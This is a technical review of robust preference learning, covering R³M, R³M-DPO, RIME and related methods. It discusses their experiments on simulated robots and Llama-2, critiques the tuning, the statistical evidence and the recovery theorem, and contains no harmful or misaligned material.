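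A flexible network may also eventually fit the false label, since the gradient on the margin stays at size λ for as long as the pair has a nonzero shift. With λ = 0.75, if the network starts to memorise the label and the margin rises from −3 past −1.10, the shift returns to zero and R³M treats the pair as clean. Keeping training short reduces this risk. Bukharin and colleagues used a single pass through the data for language models and one to five passes per round of reward training for the robots.

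The fixed allowance for random answers that Christiano and colleagues used comes closer to discarding extreme labels than R³M does. At m = −6, it leaves a pull of only 0.04, compared with 0.75 for R³M with λ = 0.75. But R³M keeps the loss convex in the margin, which is an advantage when the reward is linear. With a neural network, it is harder to see what R³M gains by giving the most suspicious labels so much influence.

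The other limitation concerns what happens between the margin and the weights. By the chain rule, the gradient of a pair's loss with respect to the network's weights has the size

pull × ‖∇m‖,

where ∇m is the gradient of the margin and ‖∇m‖ is its length. The cap limits only the first factor. If the reward is linear, ∇m is the difference between the features of the two options. Suppose there is one feature, and a flipped pair differs by 10 on it. Once its margin is below −1.10, this pair pushes on the weight with a strength of 0.75 × 10 = 7.5, compared with nearly 10 at most under the standard loss. An honest pair at m = 0 that differs by 1 pushes with a strength of 0.5, so it takes 15 such pairs to balance the flipped one.

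This is the same weakness that gives Huber's method a breakdown point of zero in regression. For language models, ∇m sums contributions from every token in both responses, so a pair of long responses can move the weights further than a pair of short ones with the same pull. An annotator who deliberately falsifies labels could do more damage by concentrating on pairs of long responses.

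## Reward learning for simulated robots

A simulator is useful for testing whether limiting each label's influence helps, because researchers know the true reward. They can compute correct labels from it, corrupt them in a known way, and then use the true reward to score the trained robot. Bukharin and colleagues did this for three robots in the PyBullet physics simulator: the two-legged HalfCheetah, the four-legged Ant and the one-legged Hopper.

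In each round of training, the robot moved under its current policy, the reward model scored its movements, and PPO used the scores to improve the policy. The program then cut the movements into segments, drew random pairs of them, labelled the pairs with one of three noise models and retrained the reward model, a small network with two hidden layers of 64 units. Each run lasted 2 million simulated time steps, and Bukharin and colleagues repeated it with 10 random seeds. They report the return (the total true reward in an episode) as a fraction of the return of a robot trained directly on the true reward, so a score of 1 means that the robot trained on labels did equally well.

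All the labels came from formulas, so these experiments involved no human judgment. In two of the three noise models, a segment was a single time step, which no person could judge.

### Three noise models, only one of them sparse

The first noise model, which Bukharin and colleagues call stochastic, labels A as preferred to B with probability σ([r(A) − r(B)] / τ), where the temperature τ is 1, 2 or 3. At τ = 1 this is the Bradley–Terry model, so every true shift is zero and the data contain no corruption in R³M's sense. Higher temperatures make errors more common. If two options differ by 1 in reward, the worse one is preferred 27% of the time at τ = 1, 38% at τ = 2 and 42% at τ = 3.

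The standard loss is still correct even at τ = 3. Dividing every reward difference by τ is the same as dividing every reward by τ, and a robot that maximises a third of the reward behaves just like one that maximises all of it. The higher temperature only means that each label carries less information. Describing these data with shifts on the original scale would require a shift for almost every pair, so the shifts would not be sparse. At τ = 2, for example, each shift would be minus half the pair's reward difference.

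The myopic model is the short-sighted annotator from *B-Pref* with a discount factor γ of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 instead of 0.9. It compares segments of 16 steps. At γ = 0.5, the final step carries half of the weight and the last three carry 87.5%. A label is wrong when the segment with the better ending has the lower total reward. If the rewards of successive steps were independent and normally distributed, 30% of labels would be wrong at γ = 0.7 and 39% at γ = 0.3. A running robot's rewards tend to be similar from one step to the next, so the real share is probably lower, but the model doesn't guarantee that it is small.

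This bias is systematic, but the reward model can't simply learn it as it could learn a bias towards length, because the network scores each step from the robot's state and action, not from the step's position in the segment. The same movement comes last in some segments and first in others, so some of the errors should cancel.

Only the irrational model fits the sparse assumption. In each batch of pairs, it flips the labels of those with the largest true reward differences. The number of flips is the batch size raised to the power p. In batches of 64, this gives 4, 8 or 16 flips for p = 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3, or 6.25%, 12.5% and 25% of the labels. Bukharin and colleagues describe these rates as sublinear, meaning that the share of wrong labels shrinks as the data grow. The share does shrink with larger batches, but with the batch size fixed at 64 it stays the same however much data the robot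 collects.

### The returns

These are the average scores under irrational noise:

| Labels flipped | HalfCheetah, standard | HalfCheetah, R³M | Ant, standard | Ant, R³M | Hopper, standard | Hopper, R³M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 12.5% | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 25% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

R³M scored higher in every cell except the first, but never by more than 0.12. Both methods' scores fell sharply with 25% of labels flipped, and the Hopper hardly learned even with 6.25% flipped.

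A simple calculation suggests why the collapse comes at 25%. Suppose the reward model has one weight, which multiplies the true reward difference, and the differences are normally distributed. When the weight is zero, all margins are zero, so each pair pushes on the weight in proportion to its reward difference. The largest 6.25% of the differences make up 18% of the total, the largest 12.5% make up 31%, and the largest 25% make up 52%. At 25%, the flipped labels therefore outweigh the correct ones, and the weight turns negative. The cap doesn't help, because it treats pairs with equal margins alike. Since both losses are convex in the weight, both methods would end up with a reversed reward. This is only a rough explanation, because a neural network has more freedom than one weight.

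The gains were larger under noise that is not sparse. With stochastic labels at τ = 2, replacing the standard loss with R³M raised Ant's score from 0.67 to 0.85 and Hopper's from 0.41 to 0.65. With myopic labels, it raised HalfCheetah's score from 0.69 to 0.79 at γ = 0.3 and Hopper's from 0.16 to 0.38 at γ = 0.7. At τ = 1, where the standard loss matches the process that generates the labels, HalfCheetah scored 0.96 with the standard loss and 0.97 with R³M.

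Oddly, a method for finding a few outliers helped most when there were none. The chosen penalty weights may help explain this. For both Ant and Hopper at τ = 2, the best λ was 0.1, low enough to give nearly all labels the same influence. That may suit very noisy labels for reasons unrelated to outliers. Under irrational noise, where outliers do exist, the best λ exceeded 0.5 only for HalfCheetah at the two lower rates.

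### How far to trust the comparison

R³M lost in only one of the 27 combinations of robot, noise model and noise rate, but the tuning favoured it. For HalfCheetah and Ant, Bukharin and colleagues tried three learning rates and three numbers of training passes, which gave nine settings for the standard loss. For R³M they also tried nine values of λ, which gave 81 settings. They then picked the setting whose policy earned the highest true return.

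Trying more settings raises the expected best score even if the extra settings are no better than the others. If all the settings were equally good and scores had a standard deviation of 0.2 between seeds, an average over 10 seeds would have a standard error of about 0.06. The best of 81 independent averages would then exceed the best of 9 by about 0.06 on average, which is as large as many of the reported gains. This assumes that the reported runs were also used to choose the settings, as the description of the tuning suggests. R³M with λ = 0.9 is also nearly identical to the standard loss, so a search that includes it should seldom do much worse than that loss.

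The scores also vary widely. At τ = 2, Ant's score has a standard deviation of 0.34 with the standard loss and 0.07 with R³M, and the difference of 0.18 between the mean scores is only about 1.6 standard errors. Hopper's gain at the same temperature is more convincing, at nearly three standard errors. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge the overlap. They also found, in a test with myopic labels, that values of λ close to the chosen one still beat the standard loss, so lucky tuning probably doesn't explain all of the gains. But someone training a real robot from preferences has no true return to use in choosing λ and would need another method.

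The shifts themselves provide more evidence. Bukharin and colleagues found a significantly larger share of wrong labels among the flagged pairs than among the others under all three noise models, so the reward models had learned enough to disagree with many of the wrong labels. However, sorting pairs by their loss under an ordinary reward model could yield a similar list. The finding also covers the stochastic model at τ = 1, where there are no outliers to identify.

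The most serious gap in the robot experiments is that they have only one baseline, the standard loss. Bukharin and colleagues cite a robot control method that handles suspect labels much more aggressively, but they did not test it.

### Dropping and flipping suspect labels

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) sorts the preference pairs into three groups each time it updates the reward model, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each label and the model's prediction. It trains normally on pairs with low divergence, leaves out those with intermediate divergence, and reverses the labels of those with the highest. For a definite preference, the divergence is the ordinary loss, −log σ(m).

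The threshold for trusting a pair comes from a short argument. Suppose the model fits every correctly labelled pair with a loss of at most ρ. It then gives the true preference a probability of at least e^(−ρ), so a wrong label has a probability of at most 1 − e^(−ρ) and a loss of at least

−log(1 − e^(−ρ)) ≈ −log ρ + ρ/2.

With ρ = 0.1, a wrong label must have a loss of at least 2.35, so the model can safely keep every label with a lower loss. In practice, Cheng and colleagues set ρ to the largest loss among the pairs trusted in the previous update. They also raise the threshold by a multiple of the standard deviation of the losses, because a learning robot keeps producing unfamiliar movements, and even correct labels for these can have a high loss. This multiple falls from 3 to 1 during training.

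The argument fails for near-ties. If two segments are equally good, either label has a loss of about 0.69, so ρ can't be small and wrong labels no longer stand out.

RIME reverses a label when its loss exceeds 3 log 10, or about 6.9, which means that the model gives the label a probability below 0.1%. A pair with a margin of −8 would exceed this threshold. Under R³M with λ = 0.75, that pair would keep pulling the model towards its recorded label with a strength of 0.75. Under RIME, the reversed pair pulls the other way with a strength of only 0.0003, because the model already gives the new label a probability above 99.9%. The reversal would matter more if later training moved the model towards the recorded label.

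A filter that relies on the reward model's predictions needs a reasonable model to start with. RIME therefore pretrains the reward model to predict a novelty bonus, which is higher for states unlike those the robot has visited. The robot also trains on this bonus before it receives any preferences.

### How much each part of RIME contributes

Cheng and colleagues built RIME on PEBBLE, an established preference-learning algorithm, and tested it in two other simulators. The DeepMind Control Suite has walking and running tasks with a maximum return of 1,000, and Meta-World has robot-arm tasks, which they scored by success rate. They flipped up to 30% of the labels at random. Averaged over five error rates, RIME raised the return of a two-legged walker from 692 to 838 and success at pressing a button from 50% to 86%. On a running task the two methods scored about the same, with 605 for PEBBLE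 and 602 for RIME.

They also added other robust training methods to PEBBLE and compared them at an error rate of 30%:

| Method | Walker (return) | Quadruped (return) | Button press (% success) | Hammer (% success) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE, standard loss | 431 | 125 | 22.0 | 8.6 |
| Label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 27.8 | 4.2 |
| Absolute error | 453 | 246 | 71.2 | 17.8 |
| Truncated series | 548 | 234 | 36.0 | 20.2 |
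| Trimming | 572 | 295 | 74.1 | 37.6 |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80.0 | 58.5 |

Label smoothing trains the model to give each label a probability of 95% instead of 100%. Absolute error and the truncated series are the closest methods to R³M because they also change the shape of the loss. Absolute error uses 1 − σ(m) as the loss, and the truncated series keeps the first four terms of an expansion of −log σ(m) in powers of 1 − σ(m). At a margin of −3, the standard loss has a pull of 0.95, compared with about 0.05 for absolute error and 0.17 for the truncated series. Both methods beat the standard loss on all four tasks, which suggests that reducing the pull of strongly contradicted labels helps robots learn.

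Trimming did even better. It drops up to 30% of the pairs, starting with those that have the largest losses. That limit equals the true error rate, which a user would not normally know.

RIME came first on every task, but the other methods lacked its pretrained reward model. In a separate test, Cheng and colleagues removed this pretraining and kept the filtering and flipping. The walker's return fell from 741 to 457 and success at pressing the button fell from 80.0% to 64.7%, both below the results for trimming. Pretraining without filtering or flipping also did poorly, with a return of 483 and a success rate of 25.8%. RIME's lead therefore depends on combining pretraining with filtering and flipping, and it is unclear whether its elaborate threshold is better than trimming when both start from the same pretrained reward model.

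Noise also increases the number of labels needed to train the robot. At an error rate of 30%, doubling the walker's labels from 500 to 1,000 raised RIME's return from 493 to 741.

In the paper's one experiment with people, five students with no background in robotics gave 100 labels to teach a Hopper to do backflips. Their choices disagreed nearly 40% of the time with a reward function that experts had written for the task. RIME learned consecutive backflips from these labels and did much better than PEBBLE. A rate that high is far from sparse, though some disagreements may reflect a different idea of a good backflip.

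We can't infer from these results how R³M would compare with RIME. The two papers use different simulators and different algorithms for improving the policy, and Bukharin and colleagues never tested uniformly random flips on robots. Short-sighted annotators are the only kind of noise that both papers cover. Cheng and colleagues used the short-sighted annotator from *B-Pref*, and RIME raised the walker's return from 763 to 952 in that test.

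### When errors depend on the behaviour

In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) tested RIME, PEBBLE and two other algorithms, but not R³M, under the same kinds of noise, at rates of 10% to 40%. They used uniform label flips and errors that depend on the movements shown, such as errors on pairs that look alike or that differ greatly in joint forces.

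One noise model flips the labels of the pairs on which the current reward model is least certain. This is almost the reverse of irrational noise, which corrupts the clearest pairs. On HalfCheetah with 30% of labels wrong, RIME's return was 473 under uniform noise and 182 under this noise. At 40%, the returns were 309 and 2. The walker, however, did better under this noise than under uniform noise at rates of up to 30%.

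RIME is unlikely to catch such errors, because a pair with a margin near zero has a small loss whichever label it carries. R³M with λ = 0.75 would have the same difficulty, so these wrong labels would keep their full influence on the reward model. They also do more damage than ordinary mistakes on near-ties, where an annotator is still right about half the time, because this noise model reverses every label in the region where the reward model's predicted margin is still near zero.

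RIME, the method designed for noisy labels, had no reliable advantage overall. Li and colleagues report that it was not consistently the best in 94% of the HalfCheetah cases, 63% of the Walker cases and 56% of the Quadruped cases. If the four algorithms were ranked at random, each would miss first place 75% of the time. RUNE was the most stable. It has no mechanism for wrong labels and encourages the robot to explore where its reward estimates are uncertain. SURF often did worst, probably because it creates additional labels with its own reward model and so multiplies any mistakes.

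The same share of wrong labels can do very different amounts of damage. Li and colleagues also asked a small vision-language model, a system that answers questions about images, to label pictures of a cart balancing a pole. It got 45.8% of the labels wrong, yet the resulting policy scored −201, on a scale where values closer to zero are better. Flipping labels uniformly at random at the same rate led to a score of −2,237. Most of the model's mistakes were on nearly identical pictures, where a wrong preference does little harm. On a harder task with a robot arm and a football, the model's labels were wrong about as often, but the robot learned nothing useful.

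Error rates are also hard to compare across papers because researchers define them differently. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026), corrupting a clear preference means either reversing it or replacing it with a tie, so a 20% corruption rate produces fewer reversed labels than it would in RIME. *PrefMoE* (2026) uses labels from crowdworkers instead of artificial noise, and its example of label filtering is a version of RIME for fixed datasets.

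*TREND* (2025) trains three reward models that pass one another the pairs they classify as clean, so that one model's mistake does not simply reinforce itself. It also gives the robot a few expert demonstrations of the task. Unlike R³M and RIME, it therefore uses evidence about good behaviour that wrong preference labels cannot corrupt. With noisy labels from a vision-language model, it raised the success rate on a drawer-opening task by more than 40%. Li and colleagues wanted to include it in their comparison, but no public code was available.

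## Fine-tuning language models with R³M-DPO

No simulator can compute the true reward of a summary or an answer, so Bukharin and colleagues tested R³M-DPO by training on real human labels, an unknown number of which were wrong. They then used another language model to judge the results.

### Training and judging

The researchers used Llama-2 7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model that Meta released in 2023, for two tasks. In the summarisation task, the model condenses a Reddit post, and the labels come from people who compared pairs of summaries. In the dialogue task, it answers a single message, and the labels come from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset, which has over 170,000 dialogues.

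Bukharin and colleagues trained the model in two stages, each a single pass through the data. They first instruction-tuned it to imitate example responses, which produced the reference model for the second stage. They then trained on the preference pairs with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model's weights and trains small matrices added to them.

The shifts act only in the second stage. For dialogue, the first stage trained the model on the preferred responses from the same preference dataset. If an annotator marked the worse response as preferred, the model learned to imitate it before R³M-DPO could limit the label's influence.

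For each task, Claude 3 Sonnet compared the trained model's responses to 800 test prompts with those of the instruction-tuned model. A judge's choice can depend on which response it reads first, so Claude judged each pair in both orders, and a response won only if Claude preferred it both times. Bukharin and colleagues report the win rate and a winning score, which is the win rate minus the loss rate, plus one. Readers can calculate each method's loss rate from these two figures. In the remaining comparisons, Claude did not prefer the same response both times.

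### Results on the original labels

The version in the conference proceedings compares R³M-DPO with plain DPO and three other methods.

- IPO (identity preference optimisation) uses a squared loss that pulls every margin towards a fixed target.
- SLiC-HF (sequence likelihood calibration with human feedback) uses a hinge loss, which pushes all pairs equally hard until their margins reach a target and then stops.
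- Data filtering trains a DPO model, discards the pairs whose margins under that model are below a threshold, and trains a second DPO model on the rest.

The win rates below are averages over three random seeds, with the published confidence intervals. The loss rates follow from the winning scores.

| Method | Dialogue, wins (%) | Dialogue, losses (%) | Summaries, wins (%) | Summaries, losses (%) |
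|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | 53.62 ± 2.01 | 20 | 51.91 ± 1.63 | 21 |
| Data filtering | 53.33 ± 0.72 | 17 | 63.20 ± 0.69 | 13 |
| DPO | 57.2 ± 3.93 | 22 | 59.95 ± 1.01 | 12 |
| SLiC-HF | 62.58 ± 1.46 | 12 | 59.5 ± 0.45 | 11 |
| R³M-DPO | 63.5 ± 3.23 | 13 | 62.29 ± 0.19 | 12 |

R³M-DPO beat plain DPO on both tasks. On dialogues the difference is 6.3 ± 5.1 points if the errors are treated as independent, and the two methods' intervals overlap slightly. On summaries the difference is smaller but more consistent, at 2.3 ± 1.0. Bukharin and colleagues do not state the confidence level, and three runs are too few to measure the spread well.

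The intervals also cover only the variation between training runs. With 800 prompts, a win rate near 60% has a standard error of 1.7 points from the choice of prompts alone. Part of this error cancels when both methods answer the same prompts, but the 2.3-point gap is only about 19 prompts and could easily be smaller on another test set.

Bukharin and colleagues write that R³M-DPO significantly outperforms every baseline except data filtering on summaries, but on dialogues it was practically level with SLiC-HF, with winning scores of 1.506 and 1.507. They point out that data filtering takes twice the training. The extra training was modest, since one run took about two hours on eight GPUs, and R³M-DPO takes extra work to tune λ.

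The tie with SLiC-HF makes sense given the shape of its loss, which is max(0, 1 − m) in the software library that Bukharin and colleagues used for the baselines, where m is the DPO margin. Under this loss, a flipped pair at m = −3 pulls on the model exactly as hard as a correctly labeled pair at m = 0. The ratio of the two pulls is therefore 1, compared with 1.5 for R³M-DPO with λ = 0.75, 1.9 for DPO and 7 for IPO. Among the three methods with the lowest ratios, a lower ratio went with a better result on dialogues, except that SLiC-HF and R³M-DPO, which were nearly equal, finished in the reverse order. On summaries, however, SLiC-HF did no better than DPO, so a lower ratio can't be the whole explanation.

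### What changed between the two versions

In the preprint, Bukharin and colleagues give one figure per method, without intervals.

| Method | Dialogue, wins (%) | Summaries, wins (%) |
|---|---|---|
| KTO | 35.75 | 39.25 |
| IPO | 54.5 | 55.06 |
| Data filtering | 55.13 | 62.63 |
| DPO | 59.88 | 57.71 |
| DPO with dropout | 61.88 | 53.88 |
| SLiC-HF | 62.25 | 58.38 |
| R³M-DPO | 64.13 | 62.13 |

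The table also includes dropout and KTO. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training, a standard way to reduce overfitting. On dialogues, its improvement over DPO was almost half that of R³M-DPO, even though it doesn't model wrong labels. KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) trains on single responses marked as desirable or undesirable. Bukharin and colleagues describe its loss as giving less weight to labels the model fails to predict. KTO still came last on both tasks, but a poor result in one comparison may reflect the settings rather than the loss.

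R³M-DPO leads DPO by 4.3 points on dialogues and 4.4 on summaries in the preprint, and by 6.3 and 2.3 in the proceedings. New random seeds could explain most of the differences between the versions, but not the fall in DPO's winning score on dialogues from 1.487 to 1.356, since the published interval for the later figure is only ± 0.02. DPO's loss rate on dialogues also doubled from 11% to 22%, while R³M-DPO's hardly changed. Something else in the DPO runs probably changed between the versions, and the larger dialogue gain in the proceedings depends on that change.

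### Flipping more labels

To test the method under more noise, Bukharin and colleagues flipped 10% or 20% of the training labels at random. R³M-DPO had a higher winning score than DPO in every case, and its lead on summaries was larger with flipped labels than without. The scores appear only in a graph, without uncertainty intervals.

The dialogue graph covers scores from about 1.49 to 1.54. DPO's three-seed score of 1.356 is far below this range, but its preprint score is almost at the bottom of it, so the flipping tests probably belong with the preprint's single runs. The narrow range also means flipping a fifth of the labels did little harm even to plain DPO.

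Other researchers have found much larger effects. Luo and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, for two epochs and compared it with DPO trained on the original labels. Flipping 20% of the labels reduced DPO's win rate from 50.0% to 41.7%. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Gao, Alon and Metzler that flipping 10% more of the labels can reduce the win rate by 30%. Training for a single pass may have protected the Llama-2 models by giving them less opportunity to memorise false labels. An instruction-tuned model is also a less demanding baseline than a DPO model trained on clean labels.

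Random flips are a fairly mild test because they have no common direction. Bukharin and colleagues knew which labels they had flipped, so they could have checked the shifts directly, but they do not report how many of those labels R³M-DPO flagged.

### Are the flagged labels wrong?

To check the flags on the original data, the researchers asked Claude 3 whether it agreed with the human labels for a subset of the training pairs. Claude agreed less often when a pair was flagged as having a positive shift, which suggests that flagged labels are more likely to be wrong than the others.

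However, Claude and the trained model could be wrong about the same pairs. If both favour long answers, for example, they will disagree with an annotator who correctly preferred a short one. As in the robot experiments, the paper also makes no comparison with the pairs that the standard loss fits worst.

R³M-DPO flagged 1.2% of the dialogue pairs and 10.8% of the summary pairs. Bukharin and colleagues take this as a sign that both datasets contain noisy labels and that the summary dataset may contain more. Both conclusions may be true, but the share of flagged pairs is a poor measure of the error rate because it depends heavily on the training settings.

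A pair gets a shift when its margin is below log(1/λ − 1), which is −0.62 for λ = 0.65 and −1.73 for λ = 0.85. All margins are zero when DPO training begins, so no pair gets a shift, even if half of the labels are wrong. If the margins later follow, for example, a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, the model ranks 31% of the pairs opposite to their labels. The table gives the share of pairs below the threshold for these margins, and for the same margins halved and doubled.

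| Margins | λ = 0.65 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zero (start of training) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Halved | 4.1% | 0.3% | under 0.01% |
| Mean 0.5, standard deviation 1 | 13.2% | 5.5% | 1.3% |
| Doubled | 20.9% | 14.7% | 8.6% |

The labels are the same throughout, and in the last three rows the model also prefers the same response in every pair. Yet the share varies from almost zero to 21%. In the third row, lowering λ from 0.85 to 0.65 raises the share from 1.3% to 13.2%, an increase about as large as the difference between the dialogue and summary datasets.

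Longer training or a higher learning rate usually makes the margins larger, and a larger β can too. For summaries, Bukharin and colleagues tried values of λ down to 0.65, β up to 0.5 and learning rates up to 0.0005. For dialogues, they tried λ down to 0.75, β up to 0.3 and learning rates up to 0.0001. The proceedings paper does not list the β and learning rate they chose for each task, so different settings could account for much of the gap between 1.2% and 10.8%.

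Luo and colleagues describe the same problem. Margins grow as a policy becomes more confident, so a fixed λ flags an increasing share of pairs. Their method divides the margins by a robust estimate of the spread before flagging suspicious labels.

Even with this correction, the flagged share is a poor indicator of the error rate. In their tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B, their method flagged 30–31% of the randomly flipped labels and 11–13% of the others. At those rates, increasing the flipped labels from 10% to 30% would raise the flagged share only from about 14% to 18%. Flags were also correct more often in the second epoch than in the first, which is a disadvantage for R³M-DPO when it is trained for one epoch, as Bukharin and colleagues did.

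### Could so few flags explain the gain?

The paper reports a 6.3-point gain in win rate on dialogues, but so few pairs were flagged that it is difficult to attribute the gain to the shifts. R³M-DPO changes the gradient only for flagged pairs. The smallest λ tried for this task was 0.75, so the cap reduced the pull of each flagged pair by less than 0.25. If 1.2% of pairs were flagged, the average reduction over all pairs was below 0.003. The average pull starts at 0.5, so the cap removed less than 1% of the total pull unless the average later fell below 0.3.

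A small change in pull could have a larger effect if the flagged pairs had unusually large gradients or all pushed the model in the same direction. The share of flagged pairs may also have been higher than the reported figure at some point during training. Otherwise, the gain more likely comes from chance or different settings, since R³M-DPO may have had up to three times as many combinations of settings to choose from as DPO. Matching each R³M-DPO run with a DPO run that uses the same seed, β and learning rate would help separate these explanations.

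The shifts are a more plausible cause of the gain on summaries, which was smaller but more consistent across seeds. With 10.8% of pairs flagged and λ = 0.65, the cap could have removed up to 0.038 per pair on average, or close to a tenth of the total pull.

### Later tests

As of October 2026, no other research group seems to have published results for R³M-DPO on a language model. No one seems to have published an extension of the method or tested its capped loss on models newer than Llama 2.

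*Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) compares its method for noisy preferences with DPO, ROPO, and cDPO and rDPO, two variants of DPO that correct for an overall flip rate. *One Goal, Many Challenges* (2025) compares its method with DPO, IPO, cDPO and rDPO. Xu and colleagues discuss R³M and keep the idea of alternating between a noise model and the language model, but reject the assumption that wrong labels are sparse. They tested their method on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B but did not compare it with R³M-DPO.

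The closest independent test is a simulation by Luo and colleagues, who fitted a linear preference model with ℓ1-penalised shifts, the same type of estimator as R³M. They tuned every method on clean validation data. In one experiment, they flipped 5% or 10% of the labels, all from pairs whose true rewards differed by at least 3.5. This should suit a sparse outlier model well, because the errors are few and obvious.

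| Method | Flipped labels flagged | Clean labels flagged | Flags that were correct | Angle error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | – | – | – | 0.150 |
| ℓ1 shifts | 99% | 34.5% | 19% | 0.121 |
| Trimmed logistic regression | 94% | 0.4% | 95% | 0.095 |
| Luo and colleagues' method | 95% | 0.8% | 91% | 0.092 |

The angle error is the angle between the estimated weights and the true ones. The ℓ1 shifts improved on DPO and flagged almost every flipped label, but they also flagged about a third of the clean ones. In a dataset of 1,000 pairs with 100 flipped labels, these rates would give about 99 correct flags and 310 false ones, so 41% of the labels would be flagged when only 10% were flipped. Trimming estimated the direction of the weights more accurately, with far fewer false flags.

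When Luo and colleagues flipped labels at random, at rates of 10% to 40%, the ℓ1 shifts reduced the relative error in the weights from 0.632 to 0.393. Most of this improvement was in the size of the weights, and the angle error fell only from 0.383 to 0.377. For a linear reward, the direction of the weights alone determines which response gets the higher reward, so the shifts did little to correct the ranking of responses.

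A linear simulation can't replace a test on a language model, where the features change during training. Luo and colleagues ran such a test for their own method and several others, but not for R³M-DPO. To include it, they would have had to choose λ again, because their benchmark uses β = 0.01. At that value, R³M-DPO with λ = 0.75 flags a pair only when the difference between its two log ratios falls below −110. If few pairs fell that low, the method would be almost identical to plain DPO.

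## What the recovery theorem proves, and how few wrong labels it needs

Bukharin and colleagues offer a proof from which they conclude that R³M learns the true reward consistently and identifies the outliers, as long as the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the dataset. Consistent learning means that the error approaches zero as the dataset grows.

### The theorem

The result, Theorem 4.4 in their paper, concerns a simplified form of single-turn dialogue. There are |S| prompts and |A| possible responses to each, and the reward is a table with |S||A| entries instead of a neural network. The data are n labelled pairs, and each pair has a true shift, which is zero if nobody corrupted its label. The theorem rests on two assumptions:

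1. At most s of the true shifts are non-zero, and none is larger than C in absolute value.
2. The true rewards add up to zero, and their squares add up to at most B. The fitted rewards must obey the same limits.

To measure the reward error, take the fitted reward difference for each pair in the data, subtract the true difference, square the result and average over the pairs. Call this average E_R, and let E_δ be the average squared error of the estimated shifts. The theorem sets the penalty weight to 1/n on an averaged loss, which is λ = 1 per pair. Then, with high probability,

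E_R + E_δ ≤ (4/γ²) · (4s/n + C₀|S||A|/n), with γ = 1 / (2 + e^(√(2B)+C) + e^(−√(2B)−C)).

C₀ is a constant that does not depend on the data. The s/n term accounts for the error from corrupted labels. The |S||A|/n term accounts for the error from estimating a whole table with limited data, and standard reward learning has an error of that order even with clean labels. Bukharin and colleagues therefore conclude that the learned reward can be as accurate as one learned from clean data if s is no larger than |S||A|. For a table of 1,000 entries, this allows about 1,000 wrong labels, which is 1% of 100,000 pairs or 0.1% of a million.

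The table also has to be small compared with the dataset. If every prompt has only one pair of responses, as is common for language models, the table has at least two entries per label, and the second term never shrinks. Bukharin and colleagues say that their result extends to rewards that are linear in a set of features. The number of features would then replace the size of the table.

### How the proof works

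The fitted rewards and shifts minimise the penalised loss, so their penalised loss can't be higher than that of the true rewards and shifts. The proof uses this inequality to bound the distance between the fitted and true values.

It starts with curvature. The loss −log σ(z) curves most at z = 0 and flattens as z moves away in either direction. The limits B and C keep z within √(2B) + C of zero, where the second derivative is at least γ. The loss therefore bends upwards by a guaranteed amount, and a solution far from the truth can't have a similar loss unless the slope of the loss at the truth makes up for it. (The proof puts the guaranteed rise at γ times the squared distance. Taylor's theorem gives half of that, so the 4 in front of the bound should be 16. This does not change how the bound depends on s or n.)

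The next step uses the ℓ1 penalty to separate corrupted pairs from clean ones. Each unit of shift that the fit wrongly gives a clean pair adds λ to the penalty and lowers the loss by at most the largest pull of any pair. If λ is at least that large, such a shift cannot lower the sum of the loss and the penalty, so all mistaken shifts on clean pairs drop out of the proof. Only errors in the shifts of the s corrupted pairs remain, and these contribute at most 2λ per unit. The sum of these s absolute errors is at most √s times the square root of the sum of their squares, which is how the number of corrupted pairs enters the bound.

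What is left is to limit the slopes. A pair's pull is always below 1, so λ = 1 is large enough for the previous step whatever the data. For the rewards, Bukharin and colleagues borrow a result about standard reward learning, in which the slope at the true rewards is random noise of size about √(|S||A|/n). Writing E for the square root of E_R + E_δ, and leaving out a small term for the probability of failure, the pieces combine into

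γE² ≤ √2 · E · (2√(s/n) + C₁√(|S||A|/n)),

where C₁² = C₀. Dividing by γE and squaring gives the theorem.

### How small s/n has to be

With a fixed table, more data make the second term arbitrarily small. The first term depends only on the share of wrong labels, so if 5% of the labels in every batch are wrong, more data do not reduce it. The theorem therefore proves consistency only if the share of wrong labels approaches zero. None of the robot experiments met this condition.

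The constants make the requirement much stricter. With B = C = 1, γ is about 0.075, and if 1% of the labels are corrupted, the corruption term is about 28. But E_R can't exceed 8 in this setting, because no reward difference can be larger than √2, so a fitted difference is at most 2√2 away from the true one, and the square of that is 8. A table of zeros, which ignores the data, has an error of at most 2. The corruption term drops below 2 only when fewer than about one label in 1,400 is wrong.

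C = 1 is also fairly mild corruption. On the clearest pair, with a reward difference of √2, honest annotators pick the better response 80% of the time. A shift of size 1 lowers this to 60%. For annotators to pick the worse response 95% of the time, C must be about 4.4, which raises the corruption term at 1% to roughly 17,000. A label that is certain to be wrong would need an infinite shift, which the theorem does not allow.

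The limit B is also awkward because it applies to the sum of squared rewards over the whole table, so a larger table needs a larger B unless its rewards get smaller. A hundred prompts with rewards of 0.5 and −0.5 for their two responses need B = 50, and γ shrinks exponentially with √B. Limiting the largest reward difference directly could fix this, since the curvature depends on the rewards only through that difference.

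Large constants are common in proofs of this kind, and a bound can scale correctly even when its numerical values are useless. The choice of λ is a more serious problem.

### At this penalty every shift is zero

The theorem holds for λ = 1 per pair. Since every pull is below 1, R³M with this λ gives no pair a shift, whatever the data, and reduces to ordinary maximum likelihood with bounded rewards. The paper does not mention this, though it follows directly from the formula it derives for the best shift.

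In *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) build on R³M's noise model and write the penalty per pair. They note that when λ ≥ 1 and their two other regularisers are switched off, the objective reduces to that of standard RLHF.

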